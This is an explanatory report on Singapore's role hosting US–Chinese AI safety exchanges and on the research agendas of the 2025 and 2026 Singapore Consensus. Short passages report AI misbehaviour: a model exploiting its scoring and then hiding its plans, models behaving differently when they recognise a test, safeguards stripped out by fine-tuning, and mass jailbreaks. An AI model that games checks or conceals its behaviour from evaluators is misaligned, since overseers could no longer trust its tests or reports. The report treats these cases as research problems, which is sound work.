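# Singapore as a neutral convener between US and Chinese AI safety researchers

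## Singapore, the two AI powers and what a convener does

Singapore, a city-state in Southeast Asia, gathered scientists from the United States, China and elsewhere in April 2025 and May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. AI safety work aims to keep AI systems reliable, secure and under human control. Singapore also runs AI Verify, a voluntary framework and software that companies use to test their own AI systems, and funds a national AI safety institute. The widest divide in this field is between the United States and China, and in a May update to its national AI strategy, the Singapore government (2026) wrote of the value of trusted partners who can "convene across divides".

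### Two countries at the frontier

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in two countries make nearly all of them: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China. Other countries are mostly customers. Writing in The Straits Times in 2026, Zenobia Chan argued in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* that Southeast Asian countries should care less about which power builds the smartest model than about whether they can reliably get a useful one.

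The risks extend beyond the makers because people can use a model over the internet from almost anywhere, and a company cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) after publishing them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argued in May that a misused model from San Francisco or Shenzhen could cause catastrophic harm in any country. Its main evidence came from computer security. Frontier models had by then found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had warned of AI-driven attacks on American banks. Carnegie expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon.

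*From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), by two former American officials, adds the danger of biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups, a worry they have heard from both Chinese and American experts. They also fear that AI could draw the two states into a conflict that neither intended. Even good domestic regulation would do little to prevent such a conflict, because the danger arises between the two governments. Edelman also points out that no state has a monopoly on AI, which private companies developed with much help from universities. A meeting of officials alone therefore leaves out most of the people who know how the systems work.

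Competition makes all of this harder to discuss. In September, CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) described Washington and Beijing as rivals over models, chips and supply chains that were still looking for ways to manage the risks. It also described Southeast Asia as a growing target of their efforts to win partners. By late October, according to AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), each power was forming its own AI bloc, and experts thought other countries might be running out of time to choose freely between the two.

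### A small state that trades with both

Singapore had 6.21 million people in June 2026, including 3.68 million citizens, according to the government's *Overall Population* (2026). Its goods trade in 2025 came to S$1,397.7 billion. *Singapore's Trade*, from the national statistics office, SingStat, attributes S$162.9 billion of this (about 12 per cent) to mainland China and S$139.2 billion (about 10 per cent) to the United States. China was its second-largest trading partner, after Taiwan, and the United States its fourth, after Malaysia, so a break with either power would be very costly.

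No Singaporean company or institute builds frontier models. AI Singapore, the national research programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asian languages, with partners including Alibaba, Google and Nvidia. ASPIRE 2A+, a national research supercomputer, has 320 Nvidia H100 chips, while frontier developers train on tens of thousands or more. Foreign companies partly make up for this lack of domestic capacity. Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research Asia have opened bases in the city, and *Threading the Needle*, a Harvard Belfer Center study of Singapore's foreign policy, notes that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have expanded there too.

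Prime Minister Lawrence Wong wants Singapore to stay open to both American and Chinese technology. Yew (2026), in *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*, reported his remarks at the end of a visit to China in November. Wong gave the example of self-driving cars. The Chinese firms Pony.ai and WeRide already run commercial trials in Singapore, and the American firm Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028. But Wong also conceded that some split between American and Chinese technology may be inevitable in sensitive, high-end areas, and frontier AI is among the most sensitive and advanced of these.

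Because Singapore has no frontier AI developer, neither side needs to worry that it will pass what it hears as host to a domestic competitor. But it also has no frontier model to bargain with, and it depends on foreign companies for access to the systems under discussion.

### Hedging and legal neutrality

Scholars of international relations use "hedging" to mean a small state's policy of keeping useful ties with rival powers while avoiding a full commitment to either. Kuik (2025), in *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging*, traces the term's spread to the late 1990s, when analysts were trying to describe how Southeast Asian states responded to China's rise. The two main older terms were "balancing", which means building up strength or alliances against a rising power, and "bandwagoning", which means lining up behind it. Kuik reports a growing consensus that hedging describes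 middle states' behavior more accurately than either older term.

*Spatiotemporal evolution of hedging effects in Asia-Pacific countries amid Sino-US competition* reviews varying definitions of hedging, including one by the political scientist Evelyn Goh. She defines it as what states do when they cannot settle on a simpler course, such as balancing, bandwagoning or neutrality, so by her definition a hedging state is not neutral. Goh finds three elements in Southeast Asian practice: indirect balancing, which in effect means encouraging another great power to stay in the region as a counterweight; broad engagement with China; and "enmeshment", or drawing the great powers into shared institutions until they have a stake in them. Regular meetings between American and Chinese scientists look much like enmeshment on a small scale.

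The disagreement over whether Singapore hedges is partly about motive. Sim Ann, a senior minister of state, said in a speech (Sim (2026), in *Transcript of Senior Minister of State in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*) that countries were "hedging against uncertainty" and that Singapore had to do the same. The Belfer Center study instead describes the refusal to align as an assertion of sovereignty. Both accounts describe the same conduct, which is what American and Chinese officials have to judge.

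Legal neutrality is much more definite. Its rules come from the Hague Conventions of 1907 and apply to wars between states. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Neutrality* (2026) lists the main duties: a neutral state stays out of such wars, gives the warring parties no military support, keeps its territory closed to them and treats them equally in private arms exports. In exchange, other states must respect its territory. Switzerland also has a "policy of neutrality", the voluntary steps it takes to make its neutrality credible. This policy is somewhat flexible. In September 2026 about 70 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a stricter version, which would have barred sanctions against warring states unless the United Nations had adopted them first. Austria's commitment is shorter and firmer. In the International Constitutional Law's *Constitutional Law on the Neutrality of Austria*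 (1955), the country pledges never to join a military alliance or allow foreign military bases on its soil.

Singapore has made no such promise. It gives American forces access to its air and naval bases, which is hard to reconcile with the Austrian rule. The Star's *‘We do not take sides, we uphold principles’* (2024) reports that the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in August 2024 that Singapore's approach is not to be neutral but to act consistently on principle and long-term national interest. He added that this consistency had reduced pressure, because a minister could give the same message in Washington and Beijing. When a member of parliament asked that November how long this position could last, the government defended it as the most sensible one available, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *PQ Reply on Major Power Blocs* (2024).

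Singapore is a "neutral" host only in the loose sense that both sides are willing to come. The Swiss foreign ministry counts legal neutrality among the things that enable Switzerland to offer "good offices", the help a third state gives to parties in dispute. Singapore has to earn the same acceptance through its conduct and usefulness, and either power can withdraw it at any time.

### Convener, mediator and venue

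A convener brings parties together, sets the agenda and looks after the result, but is not itself a main party. Much of its influence comes from work that outsiders rarely see.

A convener's work begins with the invitations, which determine which companies, universities and public bodies hear one another. If the guest list would embarrass the US or Chinese government, that government's people will not attend. Singapore's first exchange drew more than 100 experts from 11 countries, and its second drew a similar number from 12.

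The convener then sets the agenda. Hass and Edelman cite the first official US–China talks on AI, held under President Biden, as a warning. Hass called them "shambolic" because the diplomats had not done the groundwork and the two sides arrived with different ideas of what the meeting was for. A competent convener does that groundwork beforehand, choosing topics that both sides can discuss freely and leaving out those they cannot, such as export controls on chips.

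Someone also has to turn several days of argument into a text that participants will put their names to, or at least not disown. The drafter decides what counts as agreed and what is left out. In Singapore's case, the 2025 text was the Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities.

Finally, the convener follows up on the result, because a report soon goes out of date in a field that changes by the month. The Singapore government describes its task as "sustained engagement to keep channels open, build trust, and see things through". It held the second exchange 13 months after the first, with support from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology; the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers; and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

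Unlike a convener, a mediator tries to settle a dispute by carrying offers between the parties and proposing terms, and fails if no settlement follows. President Jimmy Carter mediated between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978, where the American team wrote several drafts of the agreement. Scientists who meet to compare research priorities have no dispute of that kind to settle, and their meeting can succeed even if relations between their governments get worse.

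A country that only provides a venue does far less than a convener. When Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore in June 2018, Singapore supplied security and logistics, while the American and North Korean delegations settled the agenda and the text of the joint statement.

Singapore has convened countries on other subjects. With Switzerland, it co-chaired the Friends of the COVAX Facility, a group of countries that supported vaccine sharing during the COVID-19 pandemic. It has less of a record on US–China relations. The Belfer Center study concludes that the rivalry has severely limited Singapore's ability to push the two powers to cooperate on AI governance. That may be one reason its most visible efforts have gone into bringing together experts, who can talk without an agreement between governments.

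### Official and unofficial tracks

Diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that runs many such meetings, describes the usual categories.

Track 1 is official diplomacy between governments, and only talks of this kind can commit a state to anything. American and Chinese envoys held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).

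Track 1.5 dialogues bring officials and private experts together on less formal terms. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that the third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026 and that Chinese government agencies and think tanks took part. The Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, hosted it. Newsgd, a news site in Guangdong, lists AI among the subjects, alongside trade, health care and food security.

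Track 2 is for private experts only, though many of them once held office. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019 (Tsinghua University's CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). Hass and Edelman, who take part on the American side, say that mutual interest has sustained it, since the two governments do not trust each other. Edelman says the dialogue lets experts explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". Hass admits that progress is uneven, with some rounds seeming to achieve nothing before several things move forward at once.

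Unofficial talks can lead to official ones. NTI cites the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization as a case that began on track 2 and moved to track 1. But many such talks produce no particular result. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites Concordia AI's count of 12 track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West. Singapore therefore entered a field that already had several regular participants. Its exchanges fall somewhere between track 1.5 and track 2, since a government organises them but the guests attend as experts and make no commitments on behalf of any state.

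### Singapore's AI bodies and four views of their value

Five Singapore bodies are involved. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), under Josephine Teo, makes digital policy. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), an MDDI agency, runs much of the country's AI testing policy and has worked with a Chinese state research academy to map the two countries' AI governance frameworks against each other. The AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore launched in 2023, develops open-source testing tools and had more than 250 corporate members by May 2026. The AI safety institute, at Nanyang Technological University, tests models and does safety research. The National AI Council, which Prime Minister Wong has chaired since its creation in February 2026, sits above the other four and, according to Smart Nation Singapore's *National AI Strategy*, gives strategic direction to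 the whole effort. Its flagship projects are economic, in manufacturing, finance, transport and health care. The international role is one of ten priorities in the strategy, and Singapore convenes partly because it wants AI companies to do business there.

Views on what a state like Singapore can add to AI safety fall roughly into four groups. The first holds that Singapore does the most good as a host, by bringing American and Chinese scientists together repeatedly. The second wants it to earn influence through testing and research that developers in both countries find useful. The third wants it to organise small states to press jointly for common rules. The fourth is sceptical that any of this will achieve much, because the US and Chinese governments and a handful of companies make the decisions that matter.

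## The Singapore Consensus of 2025 and 2026

### After the Paris summit

In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris AI Action Summit's closing declaration, which called for AI that is safe and trustworthy, among other things. The next global summit, in India, was a year away. Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, reported that Singapore's government chose not to wait and held the first International Scientific Exchange (ISE) on 26 April. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan it, told Davies that Paris had left a "misimpression" that people disagree about AI safety, and that Singapore had been clever to show otherwise.

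*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the government's page on the result of the Singapore Conference on AI, gives the aim as demonstrating "substantial consensus" on which areas of technical research matter. The organisers therefore wanted to display agreement as well as look for it, and a meeting with that aim will favour topics on which people already agree.

The date helped with attendance because many of the people the government wanted were already in Singapore that week for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

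A committee of eight academics planned the exchange. Three worked in the United States (Tegmark, plus Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of Berkeley) and two in China (Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University). The other three were Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Two IMDA officials and three researchers from MIT and Mila coordinated the writing.

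### Who took part in 2025

The resulting report, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), lists roughly 110 contributors, and the organisers counted participants from 11 countries. A little over 40 of the contributors are affiliated with US institutions, if London-based Google DeepMind counts as American. Fifteen are affiliated with Chinese institutions and about 20 with Singaporean ones.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI sent eleven people in total. No Chinese company sent anyone, not even DeepSeek, which had startled the industry with a cheap and capable model three months earlier. Eight of the fifteen Chinese contributors came from Tsinghua, and the others came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Concordia AI. The 2025 text therefore reflects the views of Chinese researchers more than those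 of Chinese AI companies.

Several governments sent staff from their technical bodies, including the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and France's equivalent. The list also includes the European Union's AI Office and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, but no American federal agency. The only American public body on it is New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation.

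### How the text was agreed

The planning committee members wrote a first draft before the meeting. They based it on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence that Bengio chairs and that 33 governments backed at the time. They also drew on about a dozen research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British institute and NIST, the American federal standards agency. American federal work shaped the draft even though no federal official contributed to it. The committee sent the draft to every participant, took comments in writing and in person, and revised it over several rounds. Singapore published the result on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting.

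The contributors are listed as individuals, and their views do not necessarily reflect those of their employers. Nobody voted on the text or signed it. A name on the list shows that someone took part in the process, but does not commit an employer such as OpenAI or Tsinghua to anything.

"Consensus" also has a narrow meaning here. The contributors agreed on which research problems belong on the list, but not on how to rank them. The 2025 text does not rank them, and the 2026 text acknowledges that some contributors disagree about how best to prioritise them. The 2026 text also includes a glossary that defines how it uses words such as "alignment" and "control", without claiming that its definitions are better than others.

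Where experts plainly disagreed, the Singapore Consensus records the disagreement and draws a research question from it. The clearest case is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Quoting the International AI Safety Report, the 2025 Consensus notes that some experts find this implausible within the next several years, some find it likely, and others think it only modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. It concludes that the field needs better ways to assess the risk. Sceptics and pessimists can both accept that conclusion, which is why it could go into the text, but it doesn't settle how likely loss of control is.

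### The 2025 research agenda

The Singapore Consensus arranges the research problems by "defence in depth", a safety engineering approach that uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, another may still hold. Its three parts cover assessing risk, developing safe systems and controlling them once they are in use.

The part on risk assessment begins with the weaknesses of existing tests. A benchmark may measure a model's test-taking skill more than its real-world abilities, and two tests of the same property can give very different results. The contributors wanted a science of measurement for AI, with results that other laboratories can repeat. They also asked for more "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. These studies can show whether a model helps an untrained person do something dangerous or only repeats information that is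 easy to find elsewhere.

A third problem in this part is distrust between developers and outside examiners. An examiner needs deep access to a model to test it well, but the developer fears that the model will be stolen, and the examiner fears that a developer who knows the questions will train the model to pass. The contributors asked for testing facilities where the examiner never gets direct access to the model's parameters and the developer never learns exactly which tests were run. Two companies that distrust each other could use such a facility, and in principle two countries could as well.

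The second part, on development, follows the order of an engineering project: specify what the system should do, build it, then verify that it does so. Specification is hard because a model rewarded for answers people like may learn to flatter them, and a model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to pass them without doing the work. The Singapore Consensus cites a case in which a model wrote "let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how its code was scored. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them.

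One problem in the building stage is that anyone can retrain a model whose weights are published. In research cited by the Singapore Consensus, dozens of steps of further training were often enough to remove a model's safeguards. This matters especially for China, whose companies publish the weights of many of their best models. The Singapore Consensus calls for safeguards that survive tampering and acknowledges that existing techniques are very limited. For the verification stage, it lists methods ranging from mathematical proof, which works for small pieces of software but not yet for a frontier model, to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

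The third part, on control, broadly covers ways to monitor a running system, to interrupt or override it, and to keep human supervision meaningful when the system is more capable than its supervisors. The contributors extended the idea of monitoring from single systems to the whole market. They wanted ways to trace where a model or a piece of AI-generated content came from, and records that investigators can use after an accident. The final paragraph discusses how society should prepare for failures that all of these measures miss.

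### Why rivals might share safety research

Companies and countries that compete in AI need a reason to work on this list together. The drafters point to "areas of mutual interest", research and information that a developer would gain from sharing widely, even with competitors. They took the idea from a paper of the same month by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Two of its co-authors, Saad Siddiqui and Robert Trager, contributed to the exchange.

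The 2025 Consensus argues that some safety advances give their owner little competitive edge, so the owner loses little by sharing them. An accident or a crime involving one developer's system also harms other developers, through the damage itself and through the loss of public confidence, so a developer gains when its rivals avoid accidents. The Consensus applies this reasoning to definitions of unacceptable risk, records of serious incidents, and lessons about which company safety procedures work. It also includes warnings, because a company or government that discovers that a new system could help criminals worldwide may want others to know so that they can guard against it.

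The Singapore Consensus uses civil aviation as its model for cooperation between competitors. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards, and aircraft makers share accident data. Tegmark told Davies that the AI companies in Singapore could likewise share their safety concerns without giving away their "secret sauce".

The comparison holds best for incident records. An account of how a system failed helps everyone avoid the same failure and reveals little about how to build a better product. The comparison holds less well for tests of dangerous abilities. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that methods for drawing out more dangerous behaviour from a model "could be sensitive to share". Unlike a crash report, a good test of a model's skill with pathogens might teach someone to build a weapon. Boeing and Airbus also answer to regulators who can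 ground their aircraft, and public investigators examine their accidents with or without their consent. The United States and China have no common regulator for AI, so sharing would depend on each side judging, case by case, that it gains.

### What the 2025 text leaves out

The Singapore Consensus covers technical research on general-purpose AI and excludes research on AI policy. It contains no binding rules and no promises by companies or governments. It repeatedly calls for risk thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model should trigger some action, such as adding safeguards or holding the model back, but it sets none.

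The contributors wanted safety research to speed up to match the growth in capabilities, but did not discuss whether capabilities should grow more slowly. The agenda has no budget, timetable or division of work between institutions or countries. It does not cover export controls on chips, perhaps the most contentious subject between the US and China, although one item calls for research on tracking the distribution of AI hardware, "both legal and illegal".

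These gaps result from the range of people invited. Employees of competing companies and of Chinese and European public bodies could all put their names to a list of open scientific problems, but few of them could have endorsed a threshold that might stop a product. The Singapore Consensus calls technical solutions necessary but not sufficient, and leaves the rest to "our choices".

### From the first exchange to the second

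Singapore called the 2025 text a living document and maintained the contacts behind it. On 22 January 2026, four months before the second exchange, the Beijing organisation Concordia AI hosted an afternoon session in Singapore with support from IMDA, a Singapore agency. SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026* lists updates from the International AI Safety Report and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework for managing frontier risks on the programme.

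That exchange took place in May 2026 at a hotel on the resort island of Sentosa. According to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, it was held because training methods had improved, companies were about to deploy many more AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision), and misuse was growing, from sexual images to scams and cyberattacks. The main conference ran on 18 and 19 May, and in July Singapore published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

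The drafting followed the same pattern as in 2025. A committee circulated an updated version of the 2025 text, and participants commented in writing and in person over several rounds. Contributors again took part as individuals, a condition printed under the committee members' names in Singapore AISI's edition of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

The leadership changed more than the procedure between 2025 and 2026. The committee grew from eight members to fourteen, and the three outside organisations that supported the exchange each had a seat. Five members now came from Chinese institutions, four from American ones, three from Singapore and two from Canada. The newcomers from China were Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. None of the writing coordinators in 2025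 had come from a Chinese institution, but one of the three lead writers in 2026, Oskar Galeev, was from Concordia AI. The other two, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, had coordinated the first text and were now at Harvard and Cambridge.

The wider list changed in the same way. The figures below count people by institution, not nationality, and are approximate because some organisations work in several countries.

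| | 2025 Consensus | 2026 Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| People named | about 110 | about 120 |
| American institutions | about 43 | about 33 |
| Chinese institutions | 15 | 22 |
| Singaporean institutions | about 21 | about 32 |
| Chinese companies | none | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| Staff of American frontier developers | 11 | 6 |
| American federal bodies | none | none |

The ratio of American to Chinese contributors fell from almost three to one in 2025 to three to two in 2026. Scheduling may explain part of the decline in American participation, since the first exchange took place during ICLR week, when hundreds of American researchers were already in Singapore, and the second did not. The 2026 Singaporean figure is slightly inflated because the list includes the secretariat.

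The arrival of Chinese companies matters more and is harder to explain away. Alibaba makes frontier models, and ByteDance and Huawei are also large developers. Their presence partly addresses one weakness of the 2025 text, but DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's best-known makers of open-weight models, appear on neither list. On the American side, xAI dropped out, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft fell to one person each, Meta stayed at one, and Anthropic rose from one to two.

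The official bodies also changed. The British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office returned. The new ones were India's technology ministry, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under China's industry ministry. The list therefore included a body close to China's national government but still none close to the US government.

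### What changed in the main report

In 2025 the contributors wrote mostly about what might go wrong, but by 2026 they could point to problems that had already occurred. Several AI developers had reported that their tests no longer ruled out a "high" risk of biological misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic had detected and blocked people using its Claude models to automate cyberattacks. Participants in a public competition had found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. Models had also played a part in suicides among vulnerable users, in some cases by encouraging harmful beliefs.

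The contributors concluded from this that prevention alone was failing and that society had to prepare for the failures. They therefore made "societal resilience", which had filled a single paragraph in 2025, a fourth part of the agenda beside risk assessment, development and control. It covers faster repair of software flaws, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, shared reporting of serious incidents, and better public understanding of scams and fake content. Much of this work falls to hospitals, banks, utilities and governments rather than AI laboratories. It also suits a country like Singapore, which has to cope with the effects of models that others build.

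The 2026 Consensus gives open-weight models their own section and puts the best of them 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models, depending on the ability. Safeguards that a company runs on its own servers don't protect a model that anyone can download. The most promising remedy the contributors found is applied during training. In one study, filtering texts about biological hazards out of the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as safeguards added after training did. The contributors caution that nobody yet knows which kinds of ability such filtering works for. They also recognize that open weights spread power more widely and let independent researchers study safety.

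A third set of changes concerns testing. Some models can now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, found this so often in one Claude model that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence about the model's real tendencies. Developers have also begun to use AI to supervise other AI inside their companies, including in safety tests, and the contributors worried that staff may no longer understand how their oversight works. The discussion of early warning signs includes experiments by a group at Fudan University in Shanghai alongside British and American ones. By then, scientists on both sides were studying the same question and citing each other's evidence.

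The 2026 text dropped some of the more theoretical material. The 2025 text had a section on controlling artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, systems that match or far exceed people at most mental work. That section included mathematical research on how such systems might treat their own goals. Its 2026 replacement covered fewer topics and referred in its title to "highly capable" systems instead. The contributors also added a warning against "safetywashing", which means using safety to justify research that mainly makes models more powerful.

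The case for cooperation became both broader and more cautious. The Consensus had defined areas of mutual interest as those where developers would gain by sharing. It now defined them as those where sharing carries "minimal downside risks", which is a weaker claim, and it excluded areas of sensitive intellectual property. Yet its list of examples grew to include shared filters for removing dangerous or abusive material from training data, the management of open-weight models, common protocols for identifying AI agents, and chip features that could let a country prove it was keeping an agreement without revealing its secrets. The chip features come close to arms control, since they presuppose an agreement to verify. The conclusion also went beyond science, stating that treating AI as an adversarial race between global powers served no nation's population.

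The 2026 text still sets no thresholds or binding rules and still excludes policy research, but it comes closer to policy than its predecessor. A new opening note sorts the priorities into seven areas of policy concern, such as child safety, cyber misuse and mental health. In the conclusion, the contributors write that researchers had foreseen some of the previous year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives had not been enough to avoid them. If they are right, those incidents resulted from a lack of rules and incentives, which the report was not written to supply, and more research would not have prevented them. The contributors' one request to governments was for a reporting system that would require frontier developers to be more open with evidence.

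The Singapore Consensus warns that AI that speeds up AI research might bring progress faster than society can manage. It again proposes research, to measure how far AI research has been automated and to assess how plausible and how near such an acceleration is. It also calls for work to define red lines that someone could apply in practice, but does not set them itself.

### The companion report on AI agents

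The largest addition in 2026 was a second document, bound with the main report, on managing the risks of autonomous agents. It compiles the existing practices of developers and regulators to find overlap, whereas the main report lists unsolved problems.

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can take actions such as sending messages, changing files or spending money, and a person has fewer chances to step in before a mistake takes effect. When several agents work together, one agent's error can pass to the next and grow. The drafters took such hazards from existing sources, including a report by China's cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, and guidance from several national cybersecurity agencies. They matched each hazard to a principle and each principle to working practices.

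The ten principles are arranged by stage. An agent should be designed to have no more access than its task needs ("least privilege"), carry an identity that others can trace, and leave records that investigators can check. Before and during release, the developer should test the agent for its intended use, test it against attackers, and examine how groups of agents behave together. In operation, someone should check continuously that the agent stays within its limits, and people should be able to stop, understand and oversee it.

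For each principle, the drafters set out what official documents in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union require or recommend, and then what companies do. When several sources had reached the same principle independently, the drafters recorded this as a sign of convergence. This method suits a country trying to work between two blocs because it requires no negotiation. An American standards initiative and a Chinese draft standard can agree without officials from either country conceding a point.

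The companion report describes its findings as exploratory and acknowledges the limits of this kind of agreement. Practices are still new, and countries have less in common here than in older areas of AI risk. Limited access and traceable identity are fairly well understood, but the behaviour of many agents at once remains a research problem. Two governments may also endorse the same principle and enforce it very differently. For example, "human oversight" could mean that a person approves every payment or reads a weekly summary.

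### Funding and follow-up

The agenda was supposed to direct money and effort. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, given at the second exchange, Teo (2026) spoke of "offers of funding" for the global research projects that the Consensus had prioritised, and hoped that the projects would move the group "from dialogue to action". She named no funder, sum or project, and no call for proposals tied to the agenda has come to light since.

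There is some sign of influence on policy discussion. Teo said that UNDP was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a local research community, to connect the exchange with the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cited the Consensus in a note, next to the second version of the risk framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. It cited the 2025 text, although the newer one had been out for months. The citation shows that people who write about AI governance know of the document, but not that any government has changed a rule or a budget because of it. No law or regulation based on either text has come to light.

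Joint research by American and Chinese scientists would be the most direct evidence that the meetings had changed what scientists do. No joint paper crediting the exchanges has surfaced, though one could easily exist unnoticed, since papers seldom mention that a collaboration began informally at a conference. The 2026 main report reviews a year of new work and attributes none of it to the first exchange. The clearest joint product so far is the 2026 text itself, which writers at Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI drafted under a committee with nine American and Chinese members.

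## The case for a neutral host

Supporters of hosting argue that rival powers already share some goals but underestimate how much the other side wants them. Max Tegmark made the first point to Davies in May 2025, saying, "Rival governments also don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries". He hoped governments would treat AI as they treat biotechnology, where each country has safety standards and new drugs must pass trials. The Singapore meeting left him "much more optimistic" about the next global summit than he had been after Paris.

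Singapore's government has its own reasons to host. At the second exchange, Teo warned that countries may come to rely on AI systems they "do not control and cannot fully inspect". Such countries benefit when the makers of those systems share what they know about safety. Teo called hosting a privilege, but she also called safety a vital part of Singapore's "value proposition" as an AI hub, which gives Singapore a commercial reason to keep both sides comfortable.

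Unofficial dialogue is also cheap. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a study by the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, puts the usual cost of one session at $100,000 to $300,000. Founders Pledge has helped fund such dialogues, and its study explains how they can work without claiming to prove that they do. One of the few attempts to measure the effect, in conflict mediation, found that official talks were about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial ones ran alongside them. Founders Pledge treats this as weak evidence, because the disputes that attract both kinds of talks may differ from the rest. With so little measurement, the case for unofficial dialogue depends on whether the explanations of how it works are believable.

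### What a meeting can change

The best-documented example is the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, which had run for 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua's CISS. In the 2025 Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, participants from both countries described how the dialogue had worked.

The American and Chinese teams found early on that they lacked a shared vocabulary, so they wrote parallel glossaries instead of negotiating a single text. The American version, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), lists deception and self-replication among the possible causes of loss of control. It defines "catastrophic risk" as an event that would permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary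 Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the teams exchanged 20 terms for AI risks at a round in Munich in February 2025, and each defined nine of them. China Daily reported that Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, said the point was "understanding why we define things differently". If one scientist takes "loss of control" to mean a software fault and another takes it to mean a system that resists being shut down, they can sign the same sentence and still disagree about what to do. The 2026 Singapore Consensus has a single glossary, which makes the text clearer but cannot show such differences.

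Personal trust takes longer to build. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings dialogue and now runs the Frontier Model Forum, credits privacy and dinners with building it. The teams published nothing for the first few years. The friendships they formed in person helped them through the pandemic, when they could only meet online. Nearly everyone Founders Pledge interviewed stressed the value of meeting in person. Chinese participants often read prepared statements in the formal sessions and spoke more candidly outside them.

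Founders Pledge defines trust as how far people change their minds when the other side tells them something. Meetings can lower trust as well as raise it, since they may reveal that someone is dishonest. A two-day conference of more than 100 people probably builds less trust than seven years of meetings between small teams. Trust may be more likely to form within Singapore's planning committee, which works together for longer than the conference lasts.

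A third benefit is learning what the other side fears. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, wrote crisis scenarios for the Brookings dialogue in which nobody could tell whether the accident was American or Chinese. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, which showed each what the other considered most dangerous. When they met in person, they sometimes played on mixed teams. The discussions also showed that the Chinese participants were more sceptical that AI would match human abilities across the board soon, or ever, which is useful for Americans who assume that Beijing is racing towards that goal to know.

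Political cover matters because scientists can face repercussions at home for meeting counterparts from a rival country. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a study of good practice for organisers, warned that outsiders may see participants as dealing with an adversary, and that officials may suspect them of conducting foreign policy without permission. The second suspicion has legal weight in the United States, where the Logan Act of 1799 makes some private negotiations with foreign governments a crime. An invitation from a third government to a meeting of a dozen countries is easier to defend than one from Beijing or Washington. Guest and colleagues recommended meeting on neutral ground, where neither side has symbolic control, and named Singapore and Switzerland as examples.

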